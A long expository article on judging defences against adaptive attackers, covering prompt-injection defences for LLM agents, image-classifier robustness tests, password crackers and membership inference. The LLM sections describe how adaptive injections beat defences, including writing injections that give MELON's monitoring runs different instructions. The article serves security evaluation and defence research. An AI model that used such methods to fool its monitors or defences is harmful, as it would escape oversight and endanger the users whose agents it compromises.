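The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the data the agent has retrieved. If both runs take the same action, such as sending an email, an injection in the data probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, because it found by chance injections that worked only in the real run. The researchers then gave the attacker the paper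 and the implementation. It soon wrote injections that set different instructions for the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy had therefore protected MELON in only a minority of cases, and under Kerckhoffs's principle a defence should not rely on a secret design.

### What the static scores had been measuring

Seven of the twelve defences were add-ons that the researchers could test on the same models and tasks. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work with tools such as email and a calendar. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

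| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

On this model, five of the seven defences did not look especially strong even against the static attack. The near-zero rates came from the original papers, which used other models and benchmarks. A low static rate can also come from the underlying model instead of the defence. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it couldn't have shown whether any of the seven helped. The search attack succeeded on 75% of scenarios against undefended GPT-5 Mini and on 47% with Spotlighting.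 Spotlighting may therefore offer some protection, but Nasr and colleagues report that results vary a lot between runs, and they expect a high success rate on this model too with a larger attack budget.

PIGuard reduced the search attack's success more than any other defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the agent also completed only 39% of user tasks, down from 74%, so the attack may have succeeded less often partly because the agent did less.

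### Human testers against automated search

The human testers and the search attack were compared on 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one human tester succeeded on every scenario.

This comparison favours the humans, because several hundred people could try a scenario while the search ran once. The difference was much smaller among individuals. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The result is good evidence that the search missed weaknesses somebody could find, but weak evidence that a typical skilled person is better than the search.

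The competition also shows how much a defence's measured strength depends on what testers count. On one MELON scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. MELON would have been a serious obstacle to an attacker with a single try, whereas the 100% figure comes from many people making many tries. On a PromptGuard scenario with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% without the defence to 23.8% with it. These percentages are rough because the prizes rewarded short attacks, which encouraged people to resubmit shortened versions of attacks that had already worked.

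### Other re-tests of prompt-injection defences

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) re-tested eight defences on 100 test cases, using agents built on two small open-weight models. Its white-box attacks added optimised strings to the injected text and succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence tested on each agent. One detector caught 61% of the original injections, but 1% of the optimised ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

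Part of that rise comes from the attack being stronger in general. The agent built on Llama 3 followed only 9% of the original injections with no defence, so failing defences can't explain most of the rise to above 50%. To measure what a defence contributes, a tester also needs to run the optimised attack on the undefended agent.

Google DeepMind's security team made a closer comparison on its own model, Gemini 2.0. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. They ran three automated attacks, built first on the undefended model and then again against each of eight defences. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, measured on held-out conversations.

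| Defence | Attacks built without the defence | Attacks built against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Asking the model to check itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
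| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that sees only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attack usually helped, but it made the best result worse against two of the defences. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the attack's search poor feedback, much as masked gradients do for image attacks. When adaptive and non-adaptive attacks are counted together, the success rate against the classifier that sees the retrieved text is at least 68.2%, compared with 14.8% for the adaptive attack alone.

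The same team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with safe responses. The training helped, but far less than tests with old attacks suggested. A set of 1,799 prompts containing injections built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and only 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers rebuilt their attacks for Gemini 2.5, the best one still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, though its success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% to 53.6%.

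*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, shows how an attacker gains from seeing the defender's replies. Three language models attacked each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. The first attempt succeeded in 0–1% of battles, depending on the defender. Within 15 attempts, the success rate reached 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rates were still rising. The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.

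Extra tries alone might explain such a rise, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. With 15 tries each, an attacker that remembered the earlier exchanges won 13 of 36 battles, and one without that memory won none. They also replayed successful attack sequences unchanged. These worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model but only 11.8% on a different one, which helps explain why a static attack set collected on one model can make another look safe.

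Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker gets more attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that defenders resisted less as the attacking model became more capable.

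Two other re-tests from 2026 report averages across several defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the highest attack success rate against each defence on a small Qwen3 model. The average of these rates rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. The paper used 420 cases for the static attacks but, to save money, only 40 for the adaptive ones. It calls those 40 a vulnerable subset, so some of the rise may come from the choice of cases. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents with pop-ups that looked harmless but led to malicious pages or downloads. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the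 time on average, both across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and across eleven for agents that also read the page's code.

### Defences that kept much of their score

The warning and the classifier that sees only the user's request and the response had the two lowest attack success rates in the Gemini table. The classifier never reads the attacker's text, so the attacker has little influence over it. Adding the warning to adversarial training cut the best calendar attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that the setting was narrow, with only one extra action for the attacker to trigger, and that such defences may be overfitted to it. The warning also includes an instruction not to reveal private information, which interferes when a user wants the model to share some.

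Adversarial training has done better when the training attacks were varied. RETA, a defence built by He and colleagues, teaches the agent to reason about whether its next action serves the user's task. They trained it on injections from an attacking model that earned extra reward for using new strategies. Six adaptive attacks then each succeeded at most 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models tested. RETA's developers ran these tests themselves, and the developers of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also tested their own defences.

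Other defences restrict what the agent can do without changing the model. Progent checks each action the agent proposes, such as sending an email, against a set of rules. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes and updates them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open-weight agent, averaging three runs. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They also wrote an adaptive attack designed to get the rule-writing model to permit the malicious action, which succeeded 2.6% of the time.

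When an adaptive attack does worse than the standard one, the attack itself may be weak. The researchers think that disguising the malicious request as routine may also have made the agent less likely to act on it. They tried only one hand-written template, on a weak agent. They work for a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of defence. They say the result is consistent with Progent being a harder target but doesn't establish it. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

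*RAISED* (2026) describes another defence, a training method meant to resist static injections. Its developers also tried a published adaptive attack that learns from its successes, but in most set-ups the attack never had a success to learn from. They took the stricter approach of leaving those runs out of their robustness results. A planted-weakness test, which runs the attack on a copy of the defence with a known flaw, could have helped show whether the attack was working at all.

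Controls on actions also differ in how an attacker can influence them. DeAction, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues attacked, uses the screenshot, the user's task and the agent's history to judge whether a proposed action is what the user wants. An attacker who controls part of the screenshot can influence that judgement. A rule in ordinary code isn't open to the same kind of influence, though an attacker may still find a harmful action that it permits.

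Ordinary code also did best in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held checked each response in application code before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The result is strong but narrow, since checking responses for secrets would not stop an agent from deleting a file.

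### Which defences get re-tested

Researchers who re-test defences may choose ones they expect to break. Suppose 100 defences have been published and a strong attack would break 60 of them. A researcher who can spot the weak ones could pick twelve, break all twelve and report a failure rate of 100%, when the rate for all 100 is 60%. The twelve breaks would still be real, but the reported rate would overstate how often published defences fail.

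Published re-tests vary in how open they are to selection bias. Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at one conference that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, leaving out two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine failed, so this is a fair failure rate for that kind of defence at that conference in that year. The count includes one method for detecting adversarial examples that its authors had not proposed as a defence.

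Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that each illustrated a different idea, and when they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they included only one. They report results for all thirteen of their initial choices and say they did not select them by outcome. This rules out their having dropped defences that survived, but the thirteen papers are not a random sample because they were chosen for variety.

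Nasr and colleagues also chose their twelve defences for variety, but they left out those such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because they judged that an injection was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo's static attacks and found no successful injections within its threat model, while the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defence.

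Many of these results also come from the same people. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the re-tests of 2018, 2020 and 2025, and several members of the Gemini team worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their experience probably makes their attacks stronger, but the overlap means that the re-tests are not fully independent samples of what a strong attacker can do. None of the language-model re-tests covered a complete list of defences from one conference, as the 2018 study did, so they give no comparable failure rate for language-model defences as a whole.

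## What makes a baseline attacker adequate?

Most of the defences that failed these re-tests had passed their own developers' tests because the attackers in those tests were too weak. A baseline attacker is adequate if its failure gives some reason to trust the defence. It should stay within the stated threat model, know how the defence works, use settings chosen for that defence, have a large enough budget, and combine attacks that fail in different ways. These requirements come largely from the guide by Carlini and colleagues, and each prevents a different error.

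### Five requirements and the errors they prevent

An attacker that exceeds the threat model can make a sound defence look broken. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and add limits that the threat model does not contain. For example, stopping a gradient attack after 100 steps in effect assumes an attacker who can run 100 steps but not 1,000, and Carlini and colleagues think few reasonable threat models describe such an attacker.

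If the attacker doesn't know about the defence, the test partly measures how well the defence works while it stays secret. Some papers have reported results against such a "zero-knowledge" attacker. Carlini and Wagner used one in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against it, and they now discourage others from citing their paper to justify such tests. An attacker who knows the design also has to attack all of it. If a filter cleans each image before it reaches the classifier, the attack has to go through the filter too.

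Published attacks come with default settings that their developers chose by testing against earlier defences. These settings may work badly or not at all against a new defence, and Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change the success rate by an order of magnitude. A tester who keeps the defaults may attribute a low success rate to the defence when the settings caused it.

If an attack stops too early, testers will count some inputs as robust that it would have broken with more steps. To check for this, they can plot the attack's success rate against the number of steps and see whether the curve flattens, or double the steps and see whether the attack breaks more inputs. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on small colour images usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. If the threat model limits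 the attacker's budget, for example by capping login attempts, the attacker should use all of it.

A flat curve can mislead because it reflects one attack with one set of techniques, and a new technique can make it rise again. In the password study by Ur and colleagues, the cracking tool John the Ripper made early progress on all-lowercase passwords, then found almost nothing more between ten million and several trillion guesses. The professionals' success rate jumped after ten trillion guesses, when an analyst wrote new rules based on the passwords already cracked.

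Combining attacks that work differently helps catch weaknesses that one alone would miss. Testing a classifier only with the attack its developers used to train it is especially risky, because the classifier may have learned to mask its gradient from that particular attack. Carlini and colleagues also advise against relying on the Fast Gradient Sign attack, which takes a single step. Its inventors built it to illustrate a point about neural networks, and many defences withstand it almost perfectly.

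### AutoAttack, a standard minimum for image classifiers

Testers of image classifiers can start with AutoAttack, a ready-made set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the guide by Carlini and colleagues could test defences badly, and they blamed the need to adjust the attack settings for every new defence.

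Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular white-box attack. For the usual limit on how far each pixel may change, each step of PGD computes

x_new = P(x + η · sign(g)),

where x is the current image, g is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and P moves the result back inside the permitted range. Large steps explore the range quickly and small ones search one area closely, so the result depends heavily on η, which ordinary PGD keeps fixed.

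Croce and Hein's version adjusts the step size during the run. It starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and checks whether to reduce the step size at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and no image since then has reached a higher loss.

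One of the two versions uses cross-entropy, a standard loss based on the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Suppose a classifier with three labels scores them 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. That translates into a probability of about 87%, and the gradient is usable. If the developer multiplies every score by 1,000, the classifier makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability rounds to 100% and the gradient to zero. The other version avoids this by using a ratio of differences between scores:

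−(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third highest).

In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 after the multiplication. It becomes positive when the classifier picks a wrong label. AutoAttack uses a close variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using the gradient, making up to 5,000 queries for the classifier's scores. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

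Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random classifiers from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the classifier's developers had restarted their attack 180 times. On average, AutoAttack used about as much computation as the original tests, so better settings and more varied attacks probably explain most of the difference.

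The table lists four of the models by developer. All four classify small colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection, and the figures are their robust accuracy.

| Model | Original paper | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and others, 2018 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
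| Chan and others, 2020 | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao and others, 2020 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The attacks gave roughly similar results on the model in the first row, which uses plain adversarial training. On each of the other three models, at least one attack did very badly. On the last model, which labels 79.3% of unattacked images correctly, FAB caused no new errors and Square Attack caused the most. A tester who had picked one attack in advance could have overestimated a model's robustness by 30 percentage points or more. The PGD version with the score ratio was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack.

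Croce and Hein chose these four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that assembles such a set automatically.

### Why RobustBench turns some defences away

AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a paper presented at NeurIPS 2021, report more than 120 evaluations and explain why the leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

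- classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, such as those that round each pixel first;
- classifiers that use randomness when they label an image;
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering.

Like the defences in the 2018 re-test, these often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Testing them properly requires an attack designed for the particular defence, and no standard attack had proved reliable across them. Random classifiers also pose a problem of definition, because the same image may get different labels on different runs. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests appear. A defence's absence from RobustBench therefore isn't evidence of weakness, though its developers can't cite an AutoAttack score to show that it works.

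### Necessary but not sufficient

A classifier that fails AutoAttack within the stated threat model is broken. Passing shows only that it withstood four particular attacks, though this is sometimes quite strong evidence. For one classifier of handwritten digits, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%. The certified robust accuracy was 93.32%, so no attack could have lowered the score by more than 0.64 points.

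The Xiao model in the table shows how much the standard score can overstate robustness. Square Attack uses only the classifier's output scores, yet it lowered robust accuracy more than 10 points further than the white-box attacks had, which suggested that something was interfering with the gradient. Croce and colleagues then reran Square Attack, changing only the number of random restarts from one to 30, and robust accuracy fell by more than half, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

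AutoAttack automates tuning, but it does not work out where a particular defence might fail. Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate that part of adapting to a defence. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it only as a "minimal test". RobustBench therefore invites outside attacks, flags scores that may be unreliable, and lists each defence's AutoAttack accuracy alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for it.

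### What an untuned password cracker costs

Password research has no equivalent of AutoAttack, and many studies have used cracking tools with their default settings. Hashcat and John the Ripper both take a list of words and leaked passwords and apply "mangling rules", such as adding digits or replacing an "a" with "@". Ur and colleagues ran each tool with its default rules (Best64 for Hashcat) and again with larger sets of rules written by experts. The targets were "complex" passwords, which had to have at least eight characters and include lowercase letters, uppercase letters, digits and symbols.

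| Attacker | Complex passwords guessed |
|---|---|
| Hashcat, default rules | about 2% |
| Hashcat, expert rules | 30% |
| John the Ripper, stock rules | under 3% |
| John the Ripper, extended rules | 29% |
| Professionals | 44% |

The default versions were poorly tuned and made too few guesses, because their small rule sets ran out early. A new guessing program that cracked 10% of these passwords would crack five times as many as default Hashcat but only a third as many as well-configured Hashcat.

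Weak configurations also distorted comparisons between methods. Earlier studies found that Markov models, which predict each character from the ones before it, beat probabilistic grammars, which learn patterns such as "six letters, then two digits". In those studies, the grammars in turn beat John the Ripper. When Ur and colleagues configured each method carefully, the methods performed much more alike on ordinary passwords, and the two cracking tools sometimes beat the others.

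No single well-configured tool was adequate for judging an individual password. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try. The grammar never guessed that password, because it splits passwords wherever the kind of character changes and so misses substitutions inside a word. John the Ripper never guessed "Abc@1993", which the grammar guessed after 48,670 tries. Of the complex passwords cracked by at least one of three tools, 28% were cracked by only one.

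The comparison also depends on how testers measure the attacker's budget. After a billion guesses, the grammar had cracked 20% of the complex passwords, while Hashcat and John the Ripper had each cracked less than 3%, although both later reached about 30%. But some tools make guesses much faster than others. In three days, Hashcat made 10^15 guesses on a graphics card worth about $500, and the Markov model made 10^10 on a server worth more than $10,000. Counting guesses is fair if the site uses a slow hash, because checking each guess then takes most of the time. With a fast hash, an attacker cares more about passwords cracked per hour.

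Newer programs learn to guess passwords with neural networks. Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025), in *MAYA*, found that earlier papers had often tested these programs with different maximum password lengths, numbers of guesses and data preparation. They re-implemented six of the programs and ran them on eight leaked password collections under common rules. The strongest was the oldest, FLA, which Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*. With 500 million guesses at passwords from RockYou, a gaming site, FLA guessed 60% of the test set, PassGPT 49% and PassGAN 12%. Hashcat beat every neural program except FLA on the smaller collections, and a combination of models beat the best single one.

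Hashcat fell well behind on larger collections, but the set-up may have put it at a disadvantage. As Corrias and colleagues acknowledge, it applies all its rules to one word before moving to the next, so with a large word list and a fixed number of guesses it never reaches most of the list. Their limit of 500 million guesses is also far below the trillions at which Hashcat performed best in the 2015 study. Their results support the claim that neural programs make better use of a small number of guesses, but don't show which attacker would crack more of a stolen database in a week.

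The problem persists in *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026), which adapts a language model trained on ordinary text to guess passwords. With 100 million guesses, the model recovered 22.5% of the RockYou test set, compared with 19.4% for PassGPT. The only rule-based tool tested was Hashcat with Best64, the default rules that had cracked 2% of complex passwords in 2015. Even so, Hashcat was slightly ahead at 100,000 guesses, and at ten million it recovered 4.65%, against 5.66% for PassGPT+. The paper gives no Hashcat figure for 100 million guesses and leaves out FLA. The improvement over PassGPT may well be real, but the comparison can't show that PassGPT+ is the strongest available guesser.

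### Why trivial attackers belong in every comparison

A trivial attacker uses almost no skill or information. Examples include adding random noise to images to fool a classifier and sending the same request many times to jailbreak a language model. Such an attacker is easy to run, and comparing its score with a sophisticated attacker's shows how much the sophistication adds.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on graph neural networks in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts linked by payments, using each node's features and links. An attacker adds or removes a few links to make the classifier mislabel a chosen node. Evasion attacks change the links after the classifier is trained, and poisoning attacks change them before. The researchers ran more than 453,000 experiments with six published attacks and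 a naive one of their own, L1D-RND. The naive attack changes links to nodes it selects by their features and number of links, so it isn't purely random, but it uses no gradients and no substitute model to practise on.

On networks where linked nodes tend to have the same label, L1D-RND had the worst average rank of the seven attacks against undefended classifiers. Against defended classifiers on the same networks, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. In one evasion setting, where the attacker could change a single link, the published attacks made an undefended classifier mislabel 30–36% of the target nodes, while the naive attack made it mislabel 11%. Against the GNNGuard defence, the published attacks' success rates fell to 2.5–4.3%, and the naive attack's fell only to 6.5%.

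These differences are small, and the naive attack's result varied by more than four points between runs. They do not show that L1D-RND is a strong attack, because the published attacks were mostly optimised against an undefended substitute model and lost much of their advantage once a defence was in place. Ngo and colleagues tested an adaptive version of one attack, which made little difference, but they did not test attacks designed around each defence's mechanism. An attack that does no better than L1D-RND against GNNGuard is a poor basis for claiming that GNNGuard is secure.

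A trivial attacker can also expose a faulty test. In a membership-inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Testers score the attack on records that were in the data (members) and records that weren't (non-members). Developers of large models often keep their training data secret, so researchers have had to assemble both groups themselves. The WikiMIA benchmark takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

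Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell members from non-members without looking at any model. Their simplest method for WikiMIA extracts the dates from a text and guesses "member" if none is later than 2022. At a false-alarm rate of 5% of non-members, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which did use a model. A simple classifier based on which words a text contains identified 94.7%.

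Blind methods beat the best reported attack on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined, though sometimes narrowly. The designers of one benchmark tried to remove the date problem by taking members from February 2023 and non-members from March. Even there, a blind method that picked papers containing certain words identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack.

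The word classifier learned from labelled examples in each benchmark, which a real attacker might not have, so it isn't a practical way to find training data. The published attacks may still learn something from the model, but a high score on these benchmarks can't show that they do, because dates and wording alone are enough to earn it. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers split one collection at random into training and test data. A blind guesser should then do no better than chance, so a membership-inference attack that does better must be getting information from the model.

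### A checklist for reading a paper

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any such list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item on theirs and some of the strongest defences do not. These questions are a way of finding gaps in a paper's evidence:

- Does the paper state a threat model, and does the attacker stay within it while using everything it allows?
- Did the attacker know the design, and did it attack the complete defence?
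- Which settings did the testers try, and why did they settle on the ones they report?
- What happened when they doubled the budget?
- Does at least one attack work in a different way from the others, and do the testers pool the results input by input?
- For an image classifier, did they run AutoAttack and then something designed for this defence?
- If the paper presents a new attacker, did the strongest existing one get its best configuration and a comparable budget?
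- How well did a trivial attacker do, including one that never touched the target?

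## How can you tell whether an attack failed because it was weak?

An attacker whose design seems adequate can still fail because of a bug in its code, and the resulting score looks the same as if the defence were strong. Testers can check for this by looking for results that a working attack could not produce, or by running the attack on a target they know is breakable. For a few systems, they can also compare the attack's score with a proven limit on what any attacker could achieve.

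### Results that a working attack could not produce

Carlini and colleagues recommend several sanity checks, each based on something that must hold if the attack is working:

- An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so its success rate should reach 100%. Shifting each pixel by up to half the brightness scale is already enough to turn any image solid grey, which leaves the classifier guessing.
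- Raising the limit on changes should not lower the success rate, and an attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
- A white-box attack should break at least as many inputs as a black-box one, and the tester should investigate any that only the black-box attack breaks.
- Random noise should not fool the classifier on images where a deliberate search failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random alterations on each of about a hundred images.

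Testers can also weaken the defence on purpose. If a classifier makes random choices, they can hold those choices constant and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault, which they can repair before gradually restoring the randomness. Developers often make further changes to a network to offset a defence's side effects. If the network still looks robust when the defence is removed and only those changes remain, the changes are probably interfering with the attack.

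These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them does not show that an attack is strong. Suppose an attack breaks 20% of images at the stated limit, and its success rate climbs smoothly to 100% as the limit grows. This attack passes the first two checks, but a better one might break 60% at the same limit.

### Automated warning signs

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (NeurIPS 2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned checks of this kind into a program that monitors a gradient attack for six warning signs.

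| Warning sign | What the program detects | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | Approximate the step that blocks it |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random versions |
| Silent success | The attack fooled the classifier along the way but returned a later image that does not | Keep the best image found |
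| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model that the attack used, but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on changes | Choose a different loss |

Silent success is an ordinary programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD attacks in the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples. Before the main attack, the program checks ten images for the first two signs, because either one would make a full run pointless. It checks for the next three after the main attack, and for the last if the attack is still failing.

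The researchers tried the program on seven defences whose original tests were already known to be flawed, using 100 images for each. Every original test set off at least one warning. When the researchers repaired the tests, measured robust accuracy fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. One defence, which combined several different networks, had scored 48% against a ten-step attack but scored 0% against a 100-step attack. Another compressed each image before classifying it. Its developers had attacked the network without the compression, and an attack on the whole system cut its score from 74% to 1%. As a control, the researchers attacked an undefended classifier and an adversarially trained one, which had robust accuracies of 0% and 48%. Neither test set off a warning.

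The researchers chose defences with known flaws, so these results don't show how often the program would miss a new kind of failure. Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may exist even when a run produces no warnings.

A warning can also be hard to interpret. One study ran the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack on six published classifiers. For each classifier, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images checked, and the study calls these evaluations unreliable. But an unconstrained attack may get stuck far outside the permitted range, so the warning does not show whether the true robust accuracy is lower than the measured one, or by how much.

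### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Planting a weakness in the system is a more direct check on the attack, because the tester knows there is a flaw to find. Carlini and colleagues advised trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. It is hard, though, to break a model without also removing whatever was hindering the attack.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to do this for most image classifiers. Such a classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which turns those numbers into a score for each label. The researchers keep the feature extractor and replace only the final layer. The new layer chooses between two labels, so they call their method the binarization test. For each test image, the tester takes these steps:

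1. Draw 999 random alterations from inside the permitted range, stopping slightly short of its edge. Together with the original image, these form the inner group.
2. Draw one alteration at the edge of the range by shifting every pixel value up or down by the full amount allowed. This is the planted example.
3. Run all these images through the defence's feature extractor.
4. Train a new final layer to give the inner group one label and the planted example the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
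5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image and keeping to the original limit.
6. Try roughly as many random alterations as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them changes the label.

The planted example is a permitted alteration that changes the label, so a successful attack exists for every image tested. Any permitted image that gets the second label counts as a success, so the attack doesn't have to find the planted one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The researchers also rescale the new layer's output scores to the range of the old layer's, because very large or very small output scores alone can make a weak attack fail.

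Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original attacks on thirteen published defences, using 512 small colour images. Eleven attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences those eleven had targeted, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

Sarkar and colleagues published one of those two in 2021, reporting a robust accuracy of 60.15%. Their attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed the weakness in 96% of the images, although every image had one. This led Zimmermann and colleagues to inspect the code. The network contained layers that adjust to the images passing through, and these had not been frozen during the attack, so the target kept changing. With those layers frozen and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0. On the real defence, the repaired attack cut robust accuracy to at most 1%.

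The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector to reject suspicious images. An attack on such a defence has to fool the classifier with an image the detector accepts, so the tester redraws the planted example until the detector accepts it. But the developers tuned the detector for a different task, so it may rarely reject anything on the new classifier, and an attack that ignores it could pass. The researchers therefore added an inverted test, in which the planted example is an image the detector rejects and the attack has to find one like it. An attack must pass both versions. The original attack on this defence ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

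### Two flawed tests that passed

Two of the thirteen original attacks passed the planted-weakness test even though the evaluations that used them were flawed. In one evaluation, by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked, but the developers had used it wrongly. It pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label. If the classifier had mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack pushed the image away from "dog" and sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not catch this, because its two-label classifier always labels the original image correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the test to a unit test in software, which checks one component but not how the rest of the program uses it.

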